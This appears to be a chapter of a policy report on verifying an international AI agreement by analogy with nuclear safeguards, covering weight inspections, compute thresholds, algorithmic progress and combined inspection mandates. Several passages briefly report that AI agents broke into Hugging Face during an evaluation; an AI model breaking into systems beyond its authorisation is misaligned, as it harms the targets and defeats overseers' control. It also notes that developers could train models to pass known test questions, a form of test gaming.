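The rule would have to be stricter for weights, because an inspector who leaves with a copy of them has the entire model, while one who studies a drawing of a plant leaves with only an imperfect memory of it. But inspectors would not need to read the weights, since people can learn very little from reading billions of numbers. They would only need to run agreed software on them. Inspectors could bring their tests to the developer's building, run them on an isolated computer and take away the scores.

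Inspectors would carry away little of the model even if they took every answer with them. Ten thousand answers of 4,000 bytes each come to 40 megabytes, about 0.03% of the 140-gigabyte file of weights. A greater danger is that someone could tamper with the testing computer and use it to copy the weights, so both sides would have to examine the computer beforehand.

Inspectors would also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them in advance could train the model to handle those questions without removing the underlying ability. Paragraph 8 protects only the state's information, so an AI agreement would have to add protection for the tests. Trusted execution environments are meant to protect both, so weaknesses in them could expose either.

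### What would a state declare, and what could inspectors find?

A state would declare each set of weights above the threshold, along with its hash, the version it came from, the places that store or run it and the organisations with access. It could lawfully leave out its chips and data centres, except those that hold covered weights. It could also leave out smaller models, including distilled ones, unless the agreement covered them because of their capabilities.

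Operators would keep records of access, transfers and deletions. The most useful records would again come from a third party, such as a cloud company that hosts the model or a network provider that measures how much data leaves the building. Inspectors could compare a large unexplained transfer with the size of the weights, although a thief could send the weights out slowly in small pieces.

Inspectors could visit any site that stored or ran a declared model, including backup sites and customers' data centres. They would normally have no reason to visit a chip factory, or a cluster whose owner declared no covered weights. A secret cluster could therefore be used to train a new model without appearing in any declaration, and inspectors would need other evidence before they could ask to visit the cluster.

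A successful inspection would let inspectors conclude that a declared model was the one in the register, that the operator kept it under the agreed security, that customers were using the same version and that the model had achieved certain test results. Inspectors still could not rule out other copies of the model.

### When the weights are public

Custody ends once a developer publishes weights, because anyone can download them and pass them on. The US rule stated that none of its security conditions prevented intentional publication. For an international mandate, publication raises the question of how a model could ever be removed from the accounts.

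Nuclear safeguards end when material has been consumed, diluted beyond relevant use or made "practicably irrecoverable". None of these conditions has a counterpart for published weights. Running a model does not use it up, and spreading copies does not weaken them. The third condition means that nobody can practicably recover the material for use. Nobody can get back every copy of published weights, but anyone with enough chips can still use them.

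An agreement could still stop inspecting such a model on the grounds that inspection had become pointless, but the model might still be dangerous. The US exemption for unpublished models weaker than the best published one has the same problem. It makes sense as a rule against theft but would be perverse as a safety rule, because if one company published a model that could help people make a biological weapon, slightly weaker models elsewhere would become exempt.

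A company that disliked inspections could end them by publishing its weights. An agreement would therefore need to regulate the decision to publish, for instance by requiring inspectors to test a covered model first, while a bad result could still lead the developer to keep the weights private.

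## How much computing power should count as enough to matter?

Whatever an AI agreement covered, it would need a threshold below which inspections did not apply. Without one, inspections of chips could extend to a single workstation, and inspections of training runs to students' coursework. Nuclear safeguards have such a threshold for material, called the significant quantity, and related figures for time. The thresholds proposed for AI differ by a factor of a thousand, and any fixed number would start going out of date as soon as negotiators agreed on it.

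### Eight kilograms and one month

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which inspectors cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium. The figures allow for material lost during manufacture, so they are not critical masses (the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction).

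The agency also estimates conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon. It assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the other components. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, sets these estimates against the agency's detection goals:

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
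|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Other unirradiated forms, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium, natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

INFCIRC/153 gives the aim of safeguards as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities, but it doesn't put a number on "timely" or "significant". The IAEA left the numbers to an advisory group of technical experts, who proposed values in 1977 after several years of work. The group called them provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them on that basis. The IAEA's 2022 glossary still uses the values of 8 and 25 kilograms.

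Cochran and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, argued for cutting both figures to about an eighth, or roughly 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 of high enriched uranium. They estimated that a technically advanced state could get a 1-kiloton explosion from 1 kilogram of plutonium, while a state with little expertise would need about 6 kilograms for a 20-kiloton bomb.

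The official plutonium figure is therefore reasonable for a beginner's first large bomb but too high for a skilled state that would settle for a small one. Cochran has the better argument on the wording, because a definition based on what inspectors cannot rule out should cover the skilled state too. The figure for low enriched uranium also looks too high. Cochran calculates that 375 kilograms of uranium at about 20% enrichment, which contains one significant quantity, could be enriched further to yield three significant quantities of weapon-grade uranium.

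A lower figure would change what inspectors could conclude from the same measurements. Using the accounts of the imaginary plutonium plant described earlier, inspectors could not rule out a loss of 4.5 kilograms. That is a little over half a bomb at 8 kilograms per weapon, but enough for four bombs at 1 kilogram, so the plant would fail the test even though nothing about it had changed.

Cochran finds the shortest conversion time realistic, since Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He objects that the detection goal is longer. A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the parts about three weeks before inspectors were due to detect the diversion. Even prompt detection would leave too little time for diplomacy. In 2005 the agency was also inspecting less often than its own goals implied, because it lacked resources and member states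 resisted.

Arms control negotiators have chosen other important numbers in a similar way. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government chose its number by judging how much of that uncertainty it could accept, not by calculating it from seismic data. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

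### Four proposals for AI

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in four proposed agreements. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, they cover Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, as well as *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, both from 2025. The table converts computing speeds into H100-equivalents:

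| Proposal | Training ban above | Approval or licence above | Cluster limits (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above about 100, ban above about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above about 1,000, ban above about 100,000 |

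All four aim to stop developers from building AI that people could not control, but they would intervene at different stages. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, so their ban covers training on a scale that developers had already reached. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under the draft, people could keep using it, but nobody could lawfully train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

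Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button" that governments could use to stop large training runs. Their paper is less definite than the table suggests. It gives 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling and says that crossing such a ceiling would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, later classified it as a ban.

The limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is 250 times the estimated compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Miotti and colleagues, like Aguirre, would therefore let development continue well past that model, but they would require a licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. How far developers could go would depend largely on how strictly the regulator granted licences. The cluster limits would also slow the largest runs. At 50% utilisation, the largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues allow would take more than six years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and the largest that Aguirre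 allows would take nearly eight months.

The thousandfold range comes partly from these different aims and partly from ignorance about where the danger starts. Cochran and the IAEA differ by only a factor of eight. If nuclear experts disagreed as widely as the people proposing AI limits, their estimates of the plutonium needed for a bomb would range from 8 kilograms to 8 tonnes.

An AI limit would also need a detection time. The nearest equivalent to conversion time is how long a violator needs to complete a forbidden run. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could break the 10²⁴ ban in 23 days, so monthly visits would often come too late. Daley notes that if inspectors discover a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, their finding comes too late to serve as a warning. A low limit on training is therefore better suited to continuous monitoring, as in the draft by Scher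 and colleagues. Under Aguirre's limits, the fastest lawful cluster would need months to break the ban, so inspectors could visit every few weeks.

### How fast would a fixed limit go out of date?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations by improving model design, training methods and the choice of data. Researchers call the combined effect algorithmic progress. As a result, the models that fit under a fixed FLOP limit become more capable over time.

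Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about nine times a year, based on the most efficient models, with estimates from three to 40.

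The effect compounds:

*computing power needed later = computing power needed now ÷ (yearly gain)^years*

If the computing power needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 3.7 × 10²² after three years (10²⁴ ÷ 27). If it falls by a factor of six each year, the model would take 4.6 × 10²¹ (10²⁴ ÷ 216), which is below the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues require approval. A developer could then lawfully train a model as capable as those the agreement had originally banned, without telling anyone.

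The sites involved would shrink at the same rate. The next table shows how many H100-equivalents a developer would need to match each run within 90 days, at 50% utilisation:

| Size of run today | Needed today | In three years, at 3× a year | In three years, at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 260 | 10 | 1 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,600 | 96 | 12 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 260,000 | 9,600 | 1,200 |

Satellites reveal data centres fairly reliably down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Of the runs in the table, only the one of 10²⁷ FLOP needs a larger site today. If the computing power needed for a run fell threefold each year, even that site would be just below the detectable size after three years. If it fell sixfold each year, this would take less than two years. The buildings would also use less electricity than the table implies, because newer chips do more work per watt.

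For the 10²⁴ ban, the small sites that the draft leaves unmonitored become the main problem. Sixteen H100-equivalents now need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Three years from now, the same hardware could produce an equally capable model in 54 days at the slower rate of progress, or in a week at the faster one.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of an agreement do. These sites become harder to find as they get smaller. Inspectors who monitor declared chips, or follow new ones from the factory, deal with each chip individually, so their methods still work when a dangerous run takes less computing power, though more people can then break the rules.

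The real decline could be slower for small sites. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the gains depend on scale. It compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with a possible gain of only about 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Runs of that size are far smaller than any an agreement would cover, so the result does not show how much slower the decline would be at 10²² FLOP. The paper also attributes 72% of the gains it measured at 2023 scales to one change, the adoption of the transformer design used in today's language models. Progress of that kind comes in jumps, so an agreement based on a steady rate could be badly wrong in a particular year.

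Scher and colleagues would try to slow the decline by also restricting research on AI algorithms. This makes sense, since their ban would otherwise weaken every year, but inspectors would have to check what researchers were studying as well as how chips were being used. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question of how much such a restriction would help to future research.

Nuclear safeguards have a much milder version of this problem. In the estimates Cochran gives, a highly skilled bomb designer needs between a half and just under a third as much material as an unskilled one for the same explosion. AI developers may reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by that much in a year.

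Each side in a negotiation can also exploit this uncertainty. Opponents of a test ban stressed that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The effect was real, but its importance depended on assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects similar arguments over a compute threshold. An opponent could use the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, 40 times a year, to argue that the limit would be 64,000 times too high after three years. A supporter could use the low end of the older estimates, about 1.8 times a year, to argue that it would be six times too high over the same period.

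### Does more computing power mean more danger?

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, object to using computing power as a measure of danger at all. They argue that US policymakers came to rely on it because chips are easy to count, and never settled what harm the rules were meant to prevent. Dangerous systems can be too small for any proposed compute threshold to cover. According to Gupta and Reddie, Ukraine's military uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 chip. There is also a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find the radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers.

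They also think a threshold without a defined purpose is easy to bargain away. US officials could withdraw the 2025 rule on chips and model weights without showing that the dangers had lessened, because the rule had never specified a test for those dangers.

The examples are convincing evidence that small models can be dangerous, but the four proposed agreements do not depend on small models being safe. They are meant to stop the development of very capable general-purpose AI, and a program that recognises ships is not a step towards it. An agreement on military targeting would need a different safeguarded object. The complaint that harm is undefined does apply to the four proposals, since nobody can say whether 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP is the right threshold without saying which abilities a model must not have.

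Even among general-purpose models, training compute has become a weaker guide to capability. Most 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that these included some that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated the compute used. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed US safety threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as a burden on smaller developers. He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

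If a leading model can be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ is at least ten times too high to stop it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, could perform 10²⁶ operations in under eight months. To get a leading model from that run, the site's owner would still need Anthropic's methods, which the company keeps secret and believes are more efficient than its competitors'.

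Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, concluded from the same figures that relying on a 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, IT之家 reports. He wants rules to depend on what models can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research, as well as on the size of individual training runs. He expects the 10²⁵ threshold that Anthropic has recommended since June to affect his company more than most.

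In backslashN's discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one participant took the disclosure as very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Another replied that it depends on how much computing power the most dangerous abilities require, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models still needed more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a fair reply for now, but algorithmic progress will reduce the computing power these abilities require.

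Defenders of compute thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler in 2024, usually argue that the thresholds are only a first filter for choosing which models to examine. Such a filter can tolerate some error, because a developer whose harmless model is flagged loses only some time to testing, and regulators can set the threshold low enough to miss few dangerous models. The argument works well for a law like the EU's AI Act, where officials go on to examine the model. It is much weaker for a ban, because crossing the threshold is itself the violation and no later test can correct a badly chosen number.

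Capability tests are the main alternative. Gupta and Reddie would judge a system by its effects, such as whether it can already cause serious physical or digital harm or make such harm much easier to carry out. They want regulators to keep updating a set of difficult tests. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed another option, common limits based partly on pre-training loss. As Kaplan describes them, each company would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

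But testers need a model to test, so they cannot decide in advance whether a developer may start a run. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for known dangers will miss unknown ones. They prefer to keep computing power as the trigger and use broad capability tests to adjust the threshold. Regulators would lower the threshold when a developer matched the previous best performance with less computing power. For example, if a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP achieved scores that had previously taken 10²⁵, regulators might cut the threshold to a fifth of its previous level.

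This is the most promising of these options because it bases the threshold on evidence and still lets inspectors act before training ends. But regulators would learn about an efficiency gain only after someone had used it and reported the result. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the threshold would need a substantial safety margin until tests improve.

### Who could change the number?

Amending the treaty gives each government the most control but takes the longest. Between 1957 and 2022, governments amended the IAEA's Statute only three times. If an AI amendment took five years to come into force and algorithms improved threefold a year, the old limit would be 243 times too high by the time it was replaced. The new limit would also be out of date unless negotiators had allowed for the delay.

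An agency can move faster by reinterpreting the text, as the IAEA did when Policy Paper 18 moved the starting point of safeguards. The IAEA could do this because paragraph 34(c) of INFCIRC/153 describes a purpose and leaves the details open. A treaty that sets a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves much less to interpret, although an agency could still change which computations count towards the total. To keep this flexibility, drafters could describe the kind of model they want to prevent and let a technical body set the figure. INFCIRC/153 similarly refers to significant quantities without giving figures for them.

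The IAEA can revise those quantities without amending a treaty, and critics have given it reasons to, but the plutonium figure has stayed at 8 kilograms since the 1970s. A lower figure would mean more inspections and more plants whose accounts could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. An AI agency would face similar pressure not to change its limit from companies that had built their plans around it.

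The EU's AI Act offers a middle course. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, which doesn't need a full vote of approval. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. At threefold progress a year, a three-month wait makes the threshold about a third too high, which is tolerable. But an international agency would have no parliament or courts to restrain it, as the Commission does, unless the treaty created some substitute.

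Scher and colleagues designed their agreement so that few parties would have to approve a change. Their draft allows emergency changes within 30 days, subject to a veto. That is fast enough, because if progress is threefold a year, a limit would be off by only about 9% after 30 days. The veto is more likely than slowness to be an obstacle, because the council's first two members, the United States and China, have the most advanced developers and so the most to lose from a lower limit.

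A treaty could avoid some of this by making reduction the default. It might cut the limit to a third every year unless the parties agreed to keep it. On that schedule, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 10²² in a little over four years. The limit would keep up with improvements in algorithms, but inspectors would have to enforce it at sites with only a handful of chips, and they have no reliable way to find such sites.

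## Can one mandate combine these objects, and where would it begin?

As dangerous training runs require fewer chips, inspectors can rely less on any single count or limit. Several proposals therefore combine chips, clusters, training runs and weights in one mandate. This would close some of the gaps left by a mandate that covers only one of them, but it would need more inspectors and wider access.

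### One model under four mandates

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days at a site with 20,000 H100-equivalents, at 40% utilisation:

*20,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

The company then fine-tunes the model for ten days on 500 chips at another site, which takes about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.3% of the compute used in the original run. Finally, a contractor copies the finished weights without permission and runs the model on 200 chips in another country that has signed the same treaty.

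The table assumes that the cluster mandate applies above 1,000 H100-equivalents and the mandates on runs and weights apply above 10²⁵ FLOP. The chip mandate applies to any number of chips.

| Mandate | Trigger | What must be declared | Where inspectors may go | What they may read | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A chip passes its tests at the packaging plant | All 20,700 chips | The packaging plant and all three sites | Serial numbers, shipping papers, ownership records | Everything the chips compute |
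| Clusters | A site exceeds 1,000 H100-equivalents | The 20,000-chip site | That site | Building plans, chip register, power readings | The content of the 90-day run, the fine-tuning and the copy abroad |
| Training runs | The company plans a run above 10²⁵ FLOP | The 90-day run and the fine-tuning | Both training sites | Code, data, logs and checkpoints, under strict controls | The copy abroad |
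| Weights | The company saves the first checkpoint of such a run | Each version of the model and every authorised copy | Sites that hold a declared copy | Hashes, access records and test results | The contractor's copy |

The 90-day run passes 10²⁵ FLOP on day 15 but ends well short of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. If the treaty had adopted that higher threshold, the company would have had nothing to declare under a mandate on runs or weights.

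A mandate covering both runs and chips could help if the company failed to declare the fine-tuning. Inspectors with a mandate on runs alone might never learn that the 500-chip site existed. With a mandate on chips alone, they would know about the site but have no right to ask what its chips were doing. With both, they could ask the company to account for those ten days.

Combining the objects would help less with the contractor's copy. The 200 chips would be in the register, and inspectors could in principle ask what was running on them. But they would need a reason to pick that site from thousands of similar size, and the accounts for the weights would still balance.

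### What the existing designs put first

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines three of the four objects. Inspectors account for chips, mostly where they form clusters, to enforce limits on training runs. Under the draft, the imaginary company would break the ban after about 35 hours of training. Inspectors would also monitor the sites with 500 and 200 chips, since both exceed 16 H100-equivalents.

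Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also verify that developers used only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, because a new algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

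This is a large departure from the nuclear model, which mostly leaves knowledge and scientists outside safeguards. A state that controls all its uranium does not need to control physics. The departure follows from choosing chips as the main object, because a better algorithm can make a state's limits inadequate even if it controls all its chips.

The main issue the draft leaves open is the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues say that governments need to stop training before anyone builds a model that could cause a catastrophe in ordinary use. After that, governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means. It was easier to assume in 2025 that the world had time to stop training before that point than it has been since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

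Baker and colleagues make the use of large clusters their main object. They divide verification into four tasks:

- confirm that declared models and their outputs came from the stated code and data
- confirm that those models have the required properties, such as a low score on a test of dangerous abilities
- account for all the computing time at known data centres
- look for hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips

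The six-layer design by Baker and colleagues combines different kinds of evidence more than different kinds of object. Three layers use equipment, such as power meters and network monitors, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. They intend each layer, once fully built, to verify compliance on its own, so that a state would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected.

They do not try to decide which rules are worth verifying. Inspectors might prove that a model scored below an agreed limit on a test, but someone would still have to show that the limit kept people safe. Because the design leaves out small sites, inspectors in the imaginary case would examine the 90-day run but not the fine-tuning or the copy abroad.

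Al Ramiah and colleagues would build some of the limits into the hardware. Their "pause button" combines chip tracking and export controls with measures such as a cap on the operations a chip can perform or a licence it needs to keep running. They argue that the pause button needs technical, tracking and legal measures together, and is liable to fail if one kind is missing.

Such chips could stop a forbidden run before it finished, which no inspector could be sure of doing. But whoever controlled the licences could also switch off a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. If all three legs of the tripod are essential, the agreement also cannot work until engineers have finished the hardware.

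### Monitoring first, inspections second

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari present a design in which continuous monitoring comes before inspections. They wrote the paper after a research event in April 2026, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

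In the database, parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47% of the time, compared with 5% for bilateral ones. Institutions were also eight or nine times as likely as individual states to use remote monitoring. These figures record what governments chose and don't measure what worked best. A plausible explanation for the difference is that mutual inspections are manageable between two countries but hard to organise among a hundred, and that a neutral inspectorate's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

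Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a new organisation for AI, separate from the IAEA. It would be structured like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has experience working with industry. It would borrow its technical approach from the organisation set up under the nuclear test ban treaty, which has a worldwide monitoring network of 337 facilities.

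A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with readings that operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit a site when the data showed an anomaly or a member state asked them to, and would routinely visit "top-tier facilities".

The proposal's main object appears to be large computing sites, but it does not define them, say which are top-tier, or specify what their operators must declare. Without declarations, inspectors would have trouble recognising an anomaly. A site that draws 20 megawatts is suspicious if its owner has declared 5,000 chips, but not if its owner has declared 20,000.

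In the imaginary case, the network would probably detect the large site. The 500-chip site would use about half a megawatt, about as much as many ordinary commercial buildings, and copying the weights would leave no trace in electricity or export data. This kind of monitoring suits a cluster mandate with a high limit.

The most useful part of the proposal is that an unusual reading would automatically start an inspection, without any government having to make an accusation. This matters because, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states historically have not demanded challenge inspections when a great power protected the suspected violator. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, either the United States or China could block an inspection.

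Someone would still have to decide how sensitive the trigger should be. If the network monitored 1,000 sites and raised a false alarm at 1% of them each month, inspectors would make 120 unnecessary visits a year. A less sensitive trigger would raise fewer false alarms but miss more violations. Governments would argue about the setting before they knew whom it would affect, which should make agreement easier than during a dispute.

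The database also has precedents for letting states do some of the monitoring themselves. Ten clauses forbid interfering with another party's satellites and similar means of surveillance, and seven forbid concealment from them. All 17 are in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a multilateral AI treaty that forbade obstructing such surveillance would be new and useful, since governments will probably do some of the monitoring of power use and chips on their own.

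### An order modelled on nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards demand more from a state as its material gets closer to use in a reactor or a weapon, and a combined AI mandate could increase its demands in a similar way:

| Stage | Obligations begin when | What inspectors check | Obligations end when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | It passes its tests at the packaging plant | Whether reports from makers, shippers and buyers agree | The inspectorate certifies its destruction |
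| Cluster | It exceeds an agreed size | Chips, connections, power use and chip time | The chips have gone and their new owners have reported them |
| Training run | A developer plans to exceed an agreed threshold | Samples of the run, compared with logs and chip time | Nobody uses the model or anything derived from it |
| Weights | The developer saves the first checkpoint of that run | Security of the copies and the model's abilities | The operator has deleted every known copy |

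Under a mandate on chips alone, full accounts would have to start at the packaging plant, because inspectors would have no later chance to notice a missing chip. In a combined mandate, reports could be enough at that stage. Full procedures would then start at the cluster limit, when someone had assembled enough chips to make training a leading model practical. This limit would serve the same purpose as the purity test in paragraph 34(c) of INFCIRC/153, since one chip is no more suitable for such training than ordinary yellowcake is for making fuel.

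The comparison also suggests a weakness in this order. Chip reports, like trade reports for yellowcake, would miss a sale that neither the buyer nor the seller reported, so inspectors would need to compare the reports with the packaging plant's output.

In the imaginary case, the company would report all its chips, keep full accounts at the large site and open the 90-day run to examination. It would normally only have to report the 500 chips. But the fine-tuning altered a covered model, so the company would have to declare that work, and inspectors could visit the site to check. The chips' legal status would change with their use, as the status of yellowcake drums at Blind River did when workers moved them to the production line.

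None of these stages would let inspectors find an undeclared site. For that they would need a separate right, comparable to complementary access under the Additional Protocol, to visit places where they had grounds to suspect covered activity, whether or not the state had declared any chips there. Grounds might include a whistleblower's report, or deliveries of high-bandwidth memory that did not match a factory's declared output. Without this right, the agreement would repeat the weakness that Iraq exploited before 1991.

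The stages could also come into force one at a time. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding obligations as political support grows. Chip reports would be a natural first step because they reveal no code, data or weights. But voluntary reports would provide little assurance. Scher and colleagues expect that China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

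Starting at the other end of the chain, with finished products, is easier politically but covers less. In 2025, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to create an evaluation programme for advanced AI. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a commentary from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, called the bill a great first step but criticised it for not requiring disclosure before training or before a company used a model internally. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, which supports that criticism.

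### The case against combining

A combined mandate would need many inspectors, and good ones would be expensive. Suppose it required one inspector on duty around the clock at every data centre above 10 megawatts. Five people could cover each post if each worked about 220 days a year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 such data centres worldwide, which implies roughly 1,700 to 6,600 inspectors.

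According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Salaries would total about $170 million to $660 million a year at $100,000 each, or $0.8 billion to $3.3 billion at $500,000 each. Many of those data centres contain few AI chips, so the true number of posts would be smaller. But one person on duty could not also re-run training samples or test models, which are the tasks that need the best-paid specialists.

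An agency could lose its experts as fast as it trained them. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already causes a brain drain. AI companies would also want to hire anyone who had spent several years examining their competitors.

Inspections would become more intrusive as the mandate covered more objects. INFCIRC/153 lets inspectors ask only for the minimum information they need, and this rule limits them effectively because so much of what a nuclear company knows is irrelevant to where its uranium is. If inspectors had to account for chips, clusters, runs and weights together, almost anything an AI company knew could be relevant, from its electricity contracts to its training methods. One agency would also hold all this information, making it an attractive target for spies.

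Supporters of these designs recognise the danger. Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They think this carries less risk of authoritarianism than letting a few people control a superintelligence. Baker and colleagues add that careless verification could hold back innovation and concentrate power, which is one reason they exempt small users.

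Every stage also adds a boundary for governments and companies to dispute. In the imaginary case, the company might argue that its two sites were separate clusters, or that ten days of fine-tuning did not create a new version of the model. The two governments might disagree about which of them should have prevented the contractor's copying. Even the IAEA's single boundary has been disputed. Brazil objected when the agency moved the starting point of safeguards to the middle of the conversion plant.

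An agreement with several AI thresholds would also have to revise all of them about as often as AI capabilities change. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that this happens every 6 to 24 months, whereas the procedures chemical weapons inspectors adopted in 1997 largely still work.

Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, objects more generally that verification problems make controls on frontier AI development fundamentally different from earlier controls on dual-use technology, though he considers it broadly feasible for countries to regulate domestic AI use. He is right about model weights, which inspectors cannot count. His argument is less convincing for large computing clusters, which are visible, expensive and dependent on a few suppliers.

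The objections are strongest against a mandate that tries to include every object regardless of what the mandate is for. A worldwide chip register would add little to a treaty that only required developers to test large models before release, but a ban on training would need one, because a violator could otherwise train on chips that inspectors did not know about.

### Should the object be the developer?

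Another way to avoid these boundaries is to regulate companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses.

This idea is appealing in the imaginary case because the same company did the training and fine-tuning, held the original weights and hired the contractor. An official with authority over the company could ask about all of these without first deciding whether 500 chips formed a cluster or whether the fine-tuned model was new. The official could also examine things outside the four objects, such as how the company vets its staff.

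A company is also a more stable target than a FLOP threshold. A rule for companies above a certain size or level of spending would cover a leading developer however efficiently it trained its models.

Regulators would still need a way to pick out the companies. Caputo (2025) explains that they have been able to do this by tracking scarce computing resources, and could then concentrate on the large companies best able to bear the burden. But he sees growing evidence that developers now depend less on ever-larger pre-training runs. If so, computing power will become a poorer guide to which companies matter, and regulators might have to use revenue or research spending instead. Those measures could miss a small company with a very efficient method.

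For an international agreement, the developer works better as a trigger than as the safeguarded object. A government could run a secret project in a military laboratory that had no revenue and was not a company. The contractor in the imaginary case would also escape inspection, since a person running a stolen model on 200 chips is not a large developer. Nuclear safeguards avoid this problem because they follow the material, whoever holds it. Ball and Ramakrishnan write about domestic statutes, where a government usually knows which large companies operate on its territory, so their argument does not depend on solving it.

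Inspectors also need something they can check against records. They can compare a chip register with the chips in a data hall, or a declared run with the time those chips were busy, but the company itself has no opening and closing stock to compare. A rule about developers establishes whom inspectors should visit but not what they should account for.

Lawmakers can combine the two approaches, as California did in SB 53 with its tests for training compute and revenue. A discussion draft of another US bill defines both "frontier developer" and "frontier model", with a separate term for large frontier developers (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*).

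### Evaluators in the company or approval before release

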